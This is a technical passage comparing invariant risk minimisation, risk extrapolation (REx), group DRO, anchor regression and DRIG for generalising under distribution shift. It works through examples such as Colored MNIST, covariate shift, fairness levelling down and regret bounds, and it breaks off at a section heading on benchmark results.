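If this holds for two different values of c, the terms that contain c must cancel, so either b = 0 or a = 1/(2k). If b = 0, the solutions are the invariant predictor, a = k, and the predictor that always outputs zero. If a = 1/(2k), then b² = ½ − 1/(4k²), which has real solutions if shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time. In Colored MNIST shape is wrong 25% of the time, so these extra solutions do not exist and IRMv1 works as intended.

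Extra solutions do exist in the milder case, where shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. The one with a positive b has weights of 0.625 on shape and 0.33 on colour. Its training risks are 0.15 and 0.17, below the invariant predictor's 0.18, so the limiting form of IRMv1 selects it. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, this solution's risk is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM. The penalty therefore makes the model rely more on colour. The failure was less severe in trained networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

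Adding more environments does not solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct environments already narrow the set of solutions as far as possible, and the limiting form of IRMv1 yields the same solution however many environments they add in which colour predicts the wrong label less than 28% of the time.

In the two-bit model, requiring equal risks does solve the problem, because a predictor's risk is a linear function of the rate at which colour is wrong. If the risk is the same at two different rates, it is the same at every rate, including 50%, where colour is useless. Every predictor with equal risks therefore has a risk of at least 0.18, and only the invariant predictor reaches that value. The argument also works for the logistic loss and for predictors of any form.

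Chen and colleagues prove a narrower statement about predictors that have equal risks and also satisfy the gradient condition of IRMv1. They consider the two-bit model with the squared or the logistic loss, and only odd predictors, meaning that flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. The odd predictors that meet both conditions are exactly the ones that the original definition of IRM permits, the shape predictor and the zero predictor. Two distinct training environments are enough for this result. The version in the body of their paper leaves out a restriction, which makes the scope of the result easy to overstate.

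Without the restriction to odd predictors, their proof for the squared error allows a circle of solutions that passes through these two, and some of the others use colour. This matters little in practice, because the shape predictor has the lowest risk on the circle, so minimising the mean risk would select it. But the proposition is about two bits, with a single spurious feature, and does not carry over to the Gaussian model. With two spurious features and two training environments, equal risks did not rule out the spurious rule.

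Another example from Kamath and colleagues also supports preferring equal risks. Two inputs each give an invariant predictor of the label. The first predictor has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, whose risk can rise to 0.50 in other environments. The second predictor's risk differs between training environments whenever θ does, so the REx principle selects the first of the two. Both inputs have a stable relation to the label, and comparing risks provides information that IRM does not use.

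### How many environments are enough

More training environments can rule out the spurious rule in the Gaussian example. In a third environment with a mean of (−3, 0), the rule's error rate would be 98.3%. More generally, if all environments have the same variance, a linear predictor has equal risks only if its vector of spurious weights has the same dot product with every environment's mean. The vector's dot product with the difference between any two means is then zero. With d_e + 1 environments, none of whose means is an affine combination of the others, these differences span all d_e spurious dimensions, so the spurious weights must all be zero.

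Adding environments helps only if their means vary in new directions. A third environment with a mean of (2, 1) would not help, because this point lies on the line through (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the spurious rule misclassifies 1.7% of examples for any mean on that line.

With unequal variances, d_e + 1 environments may not be enough. Suppose a single spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 4 in the second. Adding 0.47 times this feature to the invariant feature of strength 1 gives an error rate of 4.0% in both environments, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature alone. If the spurious feature instead has mean −3 and variance 1, this predictor is wrong nearly 65% of the time.

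Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a guarantee for IRM, but not for V-REx, in linear models with more than d_e environments. The guarantee also depends on a condition on the variances that they call mild, but that can never hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments because only one linear relation then connects the means. In the example just given, IRM allows a predictor that adds 0.24 times the spurious feature. In their simulation with six spurious dimensions, IRM performed about as well as ERM with up to six environments. With more than six, it performed much better under reversed correlations, but they had to tune the penalty and the learning rate carefully to prevent training from collapsing to the ERM solution.

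By comparison, the causal theorem of Krueger and colleagues requires three interventions on every input. With one invariant and two spurious features, it would need nine environments, while the Gaussian model with equal variances needs three. The Gaussian count is lower because it includes only the spurious dimensions, and no environment has to hold a variable fixed. But it assumes a particular distribution and depends on the number of hidden spurious dimensions, which nobody knows for a set of photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this number to be far larger than the number of environments in complex data. PACS, for example, has only three training environments at a time.

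For non-linear models, no such count is available, because the constructed predictor fails wherever the test data lie far from all the training environments. Training on the whole range of possible environments would remove the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or group DRO should then do just as well. Kamath and colleagues show that even infinitely many environments can be too few for IRM. In their example, a single parameter between 0 and 1 determines the environment, and the data change continuously with it. Training on every value below ¼ still does not reveal which predictors are invariant over the full range. If the distributions vary smoothly enough (analytically, in the mathematical sense) and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough for IRM's original definition.

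The penalty is also weak when the training environments are too similar. Chen and colleagues trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST in which the second environment's colour error rate moved closer to the first's, and V-REx's performance fell more sharply than IRMv1's. The variance in risk shrinks with the square of the gap between the error rates. With colour error rates of 10% and 11% instead of 10% and 20%, β must exceed 5,800 rather than 40 for the shape rule to have the better V-REx objective.

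Dividing the same data into more environments also makes each risk estimate noisier, because each environment has fewer examples. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) studies settings in which the environment is a continuous quantity, so there are many environments with few samples each. It proves that REx can then fail to identify the invariant feature, even in a simplified problem with one invariant and one spurious feature where exact risks would make the choice easy. Small mini-batches cause the same kind of problem in Colored MNIST. Adding environments will therefore remove the failures only if each one comes with a substantial amount of new data.

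## Robustness to changes in the input distribution

Krueger and colleagues also claim that REx protects against covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y|X) does not. They regard this as a significant advantage over IRM. In their comparison, group DRO handles covariate shift but does not find invariant predictors, IRM does the reverse, and REx does both. They claimed "some robustness" to covariate shift in the abstract of an early version, but dropped "some" in the published abstract.

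Krueger and colleagues argue that if P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, the relation between the whole input and the label is already invariant. There is then no feature to discard, and because IRM selects only for invariance, it gives no basis for preferring one predictor to another. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they proposed IRM.

A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would not need protection either, because ERM would find the best prediction for every input that occurs in training, however rare. Input frequencies matter when the model can't fit everything, because minimising the average loss then favours common inputs over rare ones. They can also matter for large networks that fit their training data perfectly. Krueger and colleagues cite the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO improved such a network's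 accuracy on rare groups. Group DRO does not always have this effect, as the CelebA result showed.

### Costly and cheap inputs

An example in the appendix of Krueger and colleagues takes limited capacity to the extreme. Every input is either COSTLY or CHEAP, and the model has to name the type by guessing at a fixed rate, whatever the input. Calling a CHEAP input COSTLY incurs a loss of 2, calling a COSTLY input CHEAP incurs a loss of 4, and a correct answer costs nothing. Environments differ only in q, the share of COSTLY inputs. If p is the probability of answering CHEAP, the risk is

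R_q(p) = 2(1 − p)(1 − q) + 4pq.

(Krueger and colleagues define p as the probability of answering COSTLY, but their formula and conclusions are correct only under the opposite definition.)

At p = 1/3, the expected loss is 4/3 on both types of input, so the risk is 4/3 for every q. Any other value of p raises the loss on one of the types, and an environment made up entirely of that type would have a risk above 4/3. The guess that equalises the risks is therefore also the minimax guess, with the lowest worst-case risk over all q.

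ERM looks only at the average share of COSTLY inputs. It always answers COSTLY if that share is above 1/3, and otherwise always answers CHEAP. Group DRO finds the minimax guess only if 1/3 lies between the training shares. The following table gives the probability of answering CHEAP for three pairs of training environments:

| Shares of COSTLY inputs in training | ERM | Group DRO | REx principle |
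|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Always answering CHEAP has a risk of 4 when every input is COSTLY, which is three times the risk of the minimax guess. In the first row, MM-REx switches to the minimax guess once λ_min is below −4/3. V-REx keeps answering CHEAP until β reaches about 9, then moves gradually toward the minimax guess, with p at 0.39 when β is 100.

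This protection leads to a much higher risk if the shift is small. In the first row, equalising the risks raises the mean training risk from 0.6 to 1.33, and always answering CHEAP is better in any environment where fewer than a third of the inputs are COSTLY.

The example also depends on having only two types of input. If the average loss over two types is the same for two different mixes, the losses on the types must be equal, so every mix has the same risk. With a thousand types and three environments, equal risks impose only two equations on the losses, and the model can still do badly on a type that was rare throughout training.

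Another example in the appendix combines the two kinds of shift. The input X is 0, 1 or 2, and the label is 0 or 1. The first two environments differ only in how often the label is 1 when X = 2. The third has twice as many inputs with X = 0 as the first, and correspondingly fewer with X = 1. To have equal risks in the first two environments, the model must have the same loss on both labels at X = 2, so it must give each a probability of ½ there. To have equal risks in the first and third, it must have the same average loss at X = 0 as at X = 1. Krueger and colleagues describe this as splitting the model's capacity equally between the two values, whereas ERM and IRM would split it according to how common each value is.

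### Colored MNIST with unbalanced inputs

Krueger and colleagues tested the claim on three variants of Colored MNIST. As in the original, colour is still misleading at test time, but the mix of inputs is also unbalanced. The mix would be balanced at p = 0.5, and smaller values of p make it more unbalanced. With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for the original test, V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three variants.

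To check whether IRM had simply been unlucky with its settings, the researchers drew 340 random combinations for each value of p. These varied the width of the network, the learning rate, the weight decay, the length of training, and the strength and timing of the penalty. At some small values of p, no combination brought IRM above 50% test accuracy, which is chance. V-REx exceeded it in a minority of cases:

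| Variant | Meaning of p | Share of settings in which V-REx beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of the digits 0–4 | 4.4% |
| Digit imbalance | Share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 0 and 5 removed | 23.7% |
| Colour imbalance | Share of the first of two versions of each colour | 2.0% |

Class imbalance also changes how common each label is. The other two variants leave the labels balanced and change only which digits or which versions of the colours are common.

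V-REx can therefore work under conditions where IRM failed every time, but it still failed in most cases. With colour imbalance, about 7 of the 340 combinations succeeded. A user without labelled data from the test environment would have no obvious way to identify those 7, and choosing at random would fail 98% of the time. The standard for success was also low, since a rule based on shape alone is right 75% of the time. The success rates depend on the ranges searched, so they do not measure how often V-REx would succeed for other users.

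A network can beat chance at test simply by always answering against the colour, which makes it usually wrong in training. For a separate plot, Krueger and colleagues excluded such runs by counting a run as satisfactory only if it beat chance and was more accurate in training than at test. By this measure, V-REx often succeeded more frequently than IRM when the imbalance was strong, but less frequently when it was mild. The researchers attribute the reversal to V-REx producing more degenerate runs at high p. Their caption puts the crossover at p = 0.5, which cannot be right because the plots show no values above 0.5.

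V-REx could outperform IRM when each method was tuned to perform as well as possible at each value of p. That comparison shows what the methods can achieve with knowledge of the test environment. The plots also leave out group DRO, so they cannot show whether V-REx handles the change in input frequencies better than a method without negative weights.

### Reinforcement learning

Covariate shift is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets, so its inputs change as it learns. Krueger and colleagues tested REx on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks in which the agent observes a list of numbers such as positions and speeds.

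They added spurious observations by copying one or two of these numbers and multiplying the copies by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test time. They also added a little random noise to the originals. The noise-free copies were therefore more informative about the reward, but their relation to it changed with the multiplier. The agent used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, and a network that predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions. Both shaped a shared representation of the observations.

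The researchers tuned the penalties for REx and IRM on one task, cartpole_swingup, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. They tried four penalty weights and three points in training at which to raise the penalty, and chose to use a weight of 1 and raise the penalty after 10,000 iterations. They then applied these settings to walker_walk, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and finger_spin, in which a mechanical finger spins an object. Over 10 runs of each task, REx earned more reward than IRM and ERM in the unseen test environments.

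This procedure is more convincing than the Colored MNIST comparisons because the researchers tuned on a different task from the ones they reported. It still covers only two tasks, and the deliberate change between environments is in what the copied numbers mean. The result is therefore better evidence that REx can reduce reliance on a spurious feature than that it protects against covariate shift.

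A later robotics experiment comes closer to pure covariate shift. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robot arms from camera images while varying the colours and textures of the table and background. These variations change the images but not how the arm moves or what earns reward. (Zhang also co-wrote the REx paper.) Their basic method, IBIT, trains the network to represent states alike if they lead to the same rewards and similar next states. A variant, IBIT-REx, adds the V-REx penalty to the errors of the models that predict rewards and next states.

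Both versions coped with unseen colours and textures in most of the simulated tasks, and which did better depended on the task and settings. Mozifian and colleagues then ran the best policy from each method 10 times on a real robot arm that had to touch a target. IBIT succeeded 8 times, IBIT-REx 7 times, and DrQ, a method that varies the images without an invariance objective, 5 times. With 10 trials each, chance could easily produce these differences, and the results are not evidence that the REx penalty improved on IBIT. Mozifian and colleagues also found that training with REx was volatile. They suspected that large penalties early in training were the cause, a problem Krueger and colleagues had also met on Colored MNIST.

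REx may be better suited to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data. *Domain generalisation for robust model based offline RL*, a Cambridge dissertation, uses REx when training the model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Different policies encounter different situations while the data is being recorded, but the physics stays the same, so the premise of a fixed P(Y|X) is plausible.

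Most of these tests mix covariate shift with other changes, so a gain is hard to attribute to either. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, measures the two separately. It measures covariate shift by how accurately a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs. To detect changes in P(Y|X), it compares how an input relates to the target in the training and test data, after reweighting the data to adjust for differences in the other inputs. When the task is to extrapolate over time, the shift is mostly in P(Y|X), so a poor result has a different cause from a failure under covariate shift. Such measurements would make a test of REx's claim much easier to interpret.

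### Underfitting and inherent difficulty

Raising the weight on a high-risk environment helps if the risk is high because the model underfits that environment. This regression is an example, calculated for illustration and not taken from a published result. Y equals X plus noise that has the same distribution in every environment, and the mean of X² is 1 in one training environment and 3 in the other. The model predicts Y by bX. With half the squared error as the loss, its avoidable risk is ½(1 − b)² times the mean of X², so a value of b below 1 adds more risk in the environment with larger inputs.

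Weight decay causes such a shortfall. In the basic model of Wang and colleagues, with a decay strength of 0.5, ERM settles at b = 0.75. Group DRO raises b to 0.83, and V-REx with β = 100 raises it to 0.87. In a new environment where the mean of X² is 10, the avoidable risk falls from 0.31 under ERM to 0.09 under V-REx. Krueger and colleagues claim this benefit, and here it extends to a larger shift than the one between the training environments.

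The example also weakens the contrast with IRM. In this model, IRMv1 penalises a gradient equal to b(b − 1) times the mean of X², which is zero only at b = 0 and b = 1. With a penalty weight of 1, IRMv1 raises b to 0.95. The argument that invariance does nothing under covariate shift applies to a model that can represent P(Y|X) and fits it well, but the IRMv1 penalty can still correct some kinds of underfitting.

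An environment can also have higher risk because its inputs are harder, even for the best possible model. Krueger and colleagues concede that REx cannot distinguish this from underfitting, and that it can force a model to make equally bad predictions in every environment. REx fails under unequal label noise for the same reason, but covariate shift can cause this failure even when P(Y|X) is fixed.

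In the earlier example of daylight and dusk pictures, the best classifier's error rates are 10% and 30%. Its risks are 0.14 in one country and 0.20 in the other, which has more dusk pictures. The risks can be equal only if the error rates for daylight and dusk are equal. No model can get below 30% at dusk, so the REx principle selects one that is wrong on 30% of the daylight pictures as well. This raises the risk to 0.30 in both countries without reducing the error rate at dusk.

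A milder penalty avoids this outcome. If the model can add errors on daylight pictures, doing so lowers the MM-REx objective once λ_min is below −5/3, and the V-REx objective once β is above about 72. At β = 1,000, the daylight error rate is 28.6%. Penalties large enough to have this effect are common. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports weights above 100 in the better-performing models, which is enough to make the easier country's gradient weight negative here.

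Group DRO would not sacrifice accuracy on the daylight pictures. It minimises the risk in the country with more dusk pictures, and extra errors in daylight would raise that risk too.

The example with three values of X can fail in the same way, because equal loss means a fair division of capacity only if both inputs are equally hard to predict. Suppose the more likely label has a probability of 0.7 at X = 0 and 0.9 at X = 1. Under the logarithmic loss, correct probabilities give average losses of 0.61 and 0.33. To equalise them without making X = 0 worse, the model could lower its probability for the more likely label at X = 1 from 0.9 to about 0.56, which would make its predictions much less informative for an input it can predict well.

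### Levelling down

Researchers studying fairness in machine learning have faced the same problem. Some define a fair model as one with equal risk for different groups of people, such as men and women. Krueger and colleagues point out that one proposed measure of unfairness, the absolute difference between two groups' risks, corresponds to MM-REx with two environments.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that such rules often level down. A system can satisfy them by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They are concerned about harm that closes the gap without helping the disadvantaged group. In cancer detection, for example, a system could miss more cancers in one group without finding any more in another. The classifier that makes extra mistakes in daylight levels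 down in this sense.

The objection applies only partly to REx, because in fairness research equal risk is the goal, and a needless loss to one group is a harm in itself. Krueger and colleagues use equal risk as a means of doing well in new environments, so a higher training risk can be worth accepting. In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour makes the model worse in both training environments but much better at test. Equalising risk has no such benefit with the dusk pictures, because the original classifier's error rate is at most 30% for any mix of daylight and dusk, and the levelled classifier's is always 30%.

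Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum standards that a system must meet for every group, so that it has to improve where it performs worst. A limit of 30% on the error rate in each kind of light, for example, would give no reason to make performance on the daylight pictures worse. But minimum standards would also remove REx's ability to reject a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a lower error rate than the shape rule in both training environments, so it meets any limit that the shape rule meets there.

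## When an extrapolated risk describes a real, stronger shift

Accepting a higher risk in training makes sense only if the model then does better under a larger shift. Krueger and colleagues treat the training risks as points on a plane over the space of distributions. They argue that flattening this plane makes the risk change less if the differences between training environments grow at test time. The argument is most convincing if the extended plane gives the risk in an environment that could exist. Colored MNIST meets this condition, as does linear prediction with squared error for some shifts. Statisticians have proved guarantees for the linear case.

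### Risk as a linear function of noise variance

Take again the chain in which a cause X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. Let the noise in X₁ and Y have variance 1 and the noise in X₂ have variance v. The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ then has a risk of

R(v) = (a + b − 1)² + (1 − b)² + b²v.

For given a and b, this is a straight line in v. If v is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other, the line through the two risks gives the risk at any other noise level. In particular,

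R(100) = 99R(2) − 98R(1),

because 99 × 2 − 98 × 1 = 100. With λ_min = −98, the MM-REx objective is therefore exactly the risk at v = 100. The following table gives the risks of five predictors, calculated from the formula:

| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 100 | v = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 16.4 | 160 |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 11.6 | 112 |
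| V-REx, β = 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.06 | 13.5 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The MM-REx predictor has higher risk than ERM in training but far lower risk at v = 100. It also has lower risk than the causal predictor until v passes 201, because X₂ still carries a little information about Y.

V-REx also yields the best predictor for one particular noise level, but the user can't set that level directly. The weights on the two environments at the V-REx solution are ½(1 − βb²) and ½(1 + βb²), which correspond to a noise level of v = 1.5 + βb²/2. This is 3.7 at β = 100 and 7.9 at β = 1,000. Raising it to 100 requires a β of about two million.

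Quasi-distributions are less of a problem in this setting. With normal noise, 99 times the density at v = 2 minus 98 times the density at v = 1 is negative near zero. But the mean squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the average products of pairs of variables, such as E[X₁Y] and E[X₂²]. The combination has the same averages as a real environment with v = 100, so every linear predictor has the same risk in both. More generally, a combination of risks is the risk in some possible environment exactly when the combined matrix of averages is positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative mean square.

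The risk of predicting Y by X₂ is linear in v under squared loss, but proportional to √v under absolute error. The absolute-error risk is 0.80 at v = 1 and 1.13 at v = 2. Applying the same weights, −98 and 99, to these risks gives an extrapolated risk of 33.5 at v = 100, but the true risk is 8.0.

Linear extrapolation works even worse for error rates. Suppose a feature has a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the label, with normal noise of variance v, and the model predicts the label from the feature's sign. Its error rates are 15.9% at v = 1 and 24.0% at v = 2. Extrapolating linearly to v = 100 gives 819%, but the true rate is 46%. Extrapolation can also underestimate the error rate: from training variances of 0.05 and 0.1, it gives 1.5% at v = 1, about a tenth of the true value.

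Even with squared loss, extrapolation covers only the directions in which the training environments differ. If the noise variances of two inputs both rise by 1 from one environment to the other, combining the two environments' risks can only describe shifts that raise or lower both variances by the same amount.

This limit also explains why the REx principle failed when only the noise in Y varied in training. At test, the noise in X₂ changed instead. Predicting Y from X₂ would have been the right choice if the labels had only become noisier. At a label-noise variance of 100, that predictor has a risk of 1 and the causal predictor has a risk of 100.

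### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an exact guarantee for shifts in the means of variables. An anchor is a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the time or place of measurement. Let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error (the residual), and let P_A r be the best linear prediction of r from the anchors A. Anchor regression minimises

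E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²].

At γ = 1, the two terms sum to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ adds a penalty on errors that the anchors can predict.

The anchors can simply be environment labels. P_A r is then the mean residual in each environment, and the objective becomes

Σ_e w_e Var_e(r) + γ Σ_e w_e (E_e[r])²,

where w_e is the share of the data from environment e and all variables have mean zero over the pooled data. An environment's risk is Var_e(r) + (E_e[r])². Anchor regression therefore penalises differences in the mean residual, while V-REx penalises differences in the mean loss.

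The theory assumes a linear SCM in which the inputs, the label and any hidden variables H satisfy

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

The matrix B holds the causal weights, M says how strongly each anchor shifts each variable, and the noise ε is independent of A. B and the distribution of ε must stay the same at test, while a new shift v, also independent of ε, replaces MA. Hidden confounders are allowed, and the anchors may shift Y and H directly. The guarantee is that, for every b, the objective equals the largest risk over all shifts in the set

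C^γ = { v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }.

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite, so the squared size of the shift in any direction is at most γ times the mean squared size of the training shifts in that direction. If the anchors never moved the system in some direction, no value of γ allows a shift in that direction. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), γ corresponds exactly to a class of shifts, and the anchors typically aren't available in the test data.

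In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. At test, a constant t takes the place of A. The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), and its test risk is (3 − b)² + 1 + (1 + t²)(1 − b)², which is linear in t². These formulas give the following risks:

| Method | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
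|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore differences due to A (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 28.0 |
| ERM (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal weight (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal weight does better only for shifts above about 3.46. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take this as a reason not to use causal effects for prediction when shifts are moderate. In another of their examples, where the shift affects the hidden variable, the causal weight does worse than ERM at every shift strength.

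V-REx would not improve on ERM in this example. The two environments have mean residuals of 1 − b and −(1 − b), which have the same square, so the risks are equal for every b and the variance penalty is always zero. V-REx does reduce the weight on X₂ in the chain with noise variances of 1 and 2. Anchor regression returns the ERM solution there for any positive γ, because the mean residual is zero in both environments.

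### Distributional robustness via invariant gradients

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the guarantee to changes in the variance of the noise. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimises

min_e R_e + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e − min_e R_e),

where the weights ω_e are non-negative and add to 1. At γ = 1 this is ERM on the pooled data. If γ is larger, the objective is an affine combination of the risks that gives the easiest environment an extra weight of 1 − γ, which is negative.

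With two equally weighted environments, this is the MM-REx objective with λ_min = 1 − γ/2, so the guarantee for DRIG also applies to MM-REx in that case. The value λ_min = −98 used above corresponds to γ = 198.

Shen and colleagues assume a linear SCM whose causal weights are the same in every environment. The distribution of the noise ε^e can change in any way, including through interventions on Y or on hidden variables. The noise components can also be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. Let S^e = E[ε^e ε^eᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the noise in environment e. The main further assumption is a reference environment, numbered 0, with S⁰ ⪯ S^e for every e. Its noise is the weakest in every direction, so every linear predictor has its lowest risk there. A user can check this assumption on the observed variables without knowing the causal weights.

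Under these assumptions, the DRIG solution minimises the largest risk over all test environments whose noise v satisfies

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S⁰ + γ Σ_e ω_e (S^e − S⁰).

The right side is the noise in the reference environment plus γ times the average increase seen in training. In the chain, this allows the noise in X₂ to have a variance of up to 1 + γ/2. If only one input's noise varied in training, no value of γ adds protection against more noise in the others.

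With three or more environments, MM-REx can extrapolate to an impossible environment, which DRIG avoids. Suppose that two effects of Y each have a noise variance of 1 in the reference environment, that a second environment raises the first variance to 3, and that a third raises the second variance to 3. If MM-REx with λ_min = −1 gives the third environment a weight of 3 and the others −1 each, the combined noise variances are −1 and 7, but a variance cannot be negative. DRIG with γ = 6 and equal ω_e gives the reference environment a weight of −3 and the others 2 each, so both variances are 5. DRIG's combination always describes a possible environment because every increase over the reference environment has a positive weight.

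If the only shifts are in the mean and the reference environment has none, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. Shen and colleagues describe DRIG as protecting against more shifts than anchor regression because it also uses changes in variance, but this depends on having an unshifted reference environment. The example with A = ±1 has no such environment, and S^e is the same in both environments. DRIG therefore returns the ERM solution, as V-REx does, while anchor regression still improves on ERM for larger shifts.

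The reference assumption can also fail in other ways, but Shen and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee under weaker conditions. They simulated 10,000 sets of three environments with no reference environment, and the weaker conditions held in 3,480 of them, although they had built part of those conditions into every set.

As γ grows without limit, DRIG recovers the causal weights if the environments include interventions on every input and none on Y or hidden variables. Two environments can be enough if the noise in every input is stronger in one than in the other. The REx theorem for linear models requires three interventions on each input.

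According to Shen and colleagues, V-REx and IRM have no guarantee against shifts of limited size, which is true when β is chosen in advance. But with two environments, one of which is a reference environment, the V-REx solution is the DRIG solution for some γ. After training, a user could calculate that γ from the weights on the two environments, as in the chain.

DRIG's γ must also be chosen, which requires knowing how large the test shifts may be or having some data from the test environment. Shen and colleagues tested several values on measurements of gene activity in single cells, where each environment is an intervention on one gene. They trained on ten genes, with 11,485 cells that had no intervention and ten intervention environments, and tested on interventions on other genes. The largest squared error across 50 test environments fell as γ rose, but changed little once γ was above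 5. DRIG generally did better than anchor regression and group DRO.

The researchers had picked the 50 environments where a model trained without interventions did worst. This choice favours robust methods over that model but is less informative about how the robust methods rank against each other. DRIG also did better than ERM, anchor regression and group DRO in a test on heart rates of intensive-care patients, even though the reference assumption did not hold. That test set had only 67 patients.

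### A repeated game against an adversary

In their work on online learning, Rosenfeld and colleagues drop the assumptions about causes and consider every affine combination with bounded weights. To measure how hard extrapolation is, they extend their one-round game to T rounds. In each round, a learner picks a model and an adversary picks weights. The learner incurs the combined risk and can then retrain.

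Rosenfeld and colleagues score the learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If the learner's losses add up to 60 over 100 rounds and the best fixed model's add up to 50, the learner's regret is 10. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average excess loss per round tends to zero. They prefer this measure because real test environments are rarely chosen by an opponent, and a learner should be able to improve as it sees more of them.

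If the adversary can choose only mixtures and the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the smallest regret any learner can guarantee grows as log T. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. The lower bound depends on how much the environments' gradients differ, not on how many environments there are.

With negative weights, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against an adversary that sees the learner's choice before responding. The proof uses a model with one parameter b and two environments. For λ_min = −1, their risks are

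R₁ = b² and R₂ = b⁴ + b²/2.

If the learner picks b between −1 and 1, the adversary uses weights of 2 and −1. The loss is then 2R₁ − R₂ = 1.5b² − b⁴, which is never negative in that range. For any other b, the adversary uses R₁ alone, and the loss is at least 1.

If the learner picks a b outside the range in at least half of the rounds, its total loss is at least T/2, while b = 0 would have had a total loss of zero. If it does so in fewer than half, the best fixed choice is at least as good as b = 2, which has a loss of 4 when the adversary uses R₁ and −10 when it uses the combination. The total loss for b = 2 is therefore below −3T, while the learner's is at least zero. Regret grows in proportion to T in both cases.

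But a squared error of −10 is impossible. Rosenfeld and colleagues produce these risks with a regression problem in which the second environment's examples never occur in the first, so the combination gives those examples a total probability of −1. If every permitted combination were a real distribution, its risk would be an average of convex losses and therefore convex. ERM would then again have a regret of order log T, given bounded gradients and the strongly convex losses that the game assumes. The negative result therefore applies to quasi-distributions and does not show that larger but possible shifts are hard to learn.

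Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider a weaker adversary that must fix its whole sequence of weights in advance. Sublinear regret is then possible but NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee it unless P = NP. The proof encodes a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected, as a combination of two convex risks. The combined risk is again not convex, so it can't come from a real distribution under a convex loss.

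They also prove that regret against this weaker adversary must grow at least as fast as √T. The game fixes the environments at the start, but their proof lets the environments' risks change from round to round, so it doesn't fully settle the fixed case.

A noisy form of ERM, which minimises the sum of past risks plus a random linear function of the parameters, reaches the √T rate. The noise is needed because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices and plan the sequence around them. The method is optimal only in that its worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes that the learner can approximately solve a non-convex minimisation problem in every round.

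These results add to Rosenfeld and colleagues' doubts about this definition of extrapolation. ERM is optimal under the definition, but in practice it often fails on new environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting the training distributions may suit shifts between subpopulations but may be the wrong model for extrapolation to new environments. They leave open which definition should replace it.

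The bounds rule out a better worst-case rate than that of noisy ERM unless one adds assumptions about the shifts, as anchor regression and DRIG do. They have little bearing on V-REx as people use it, because they don't rank V-REx and ERM on any particular set of environments and they concern a learner that retrains after every round. In the chain, ERM trained at v = 1 and v = 2 has a risk of 16.4 when first tested at v = 100, and this falls to 1.02 once that environment is added to its training data. Over many rounds the first failure adds almost nothing to the average regret, but a model trained once and then deployed would still have a risk of 16.4 in that environment.

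## Benchmark results and independent comparisons

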